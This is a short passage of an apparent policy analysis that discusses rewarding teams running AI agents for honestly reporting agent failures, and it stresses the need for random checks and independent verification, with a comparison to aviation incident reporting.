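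Honest reporting doesn't make an unreliable agent safe, so the company would still need to limit the failure rate found in random checks. It should also reward the share of failures reported rather than the number, or teams will file trivial reports to collect the reward. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on teams that run AI agents, and aviation offers only partial support, because pilots who report mistakes gain protection from punishment rather than lighter supervision. The approach also depends on independent checks, because without them the company can't tell a team that reports nearly all its failures from one that just reports many.
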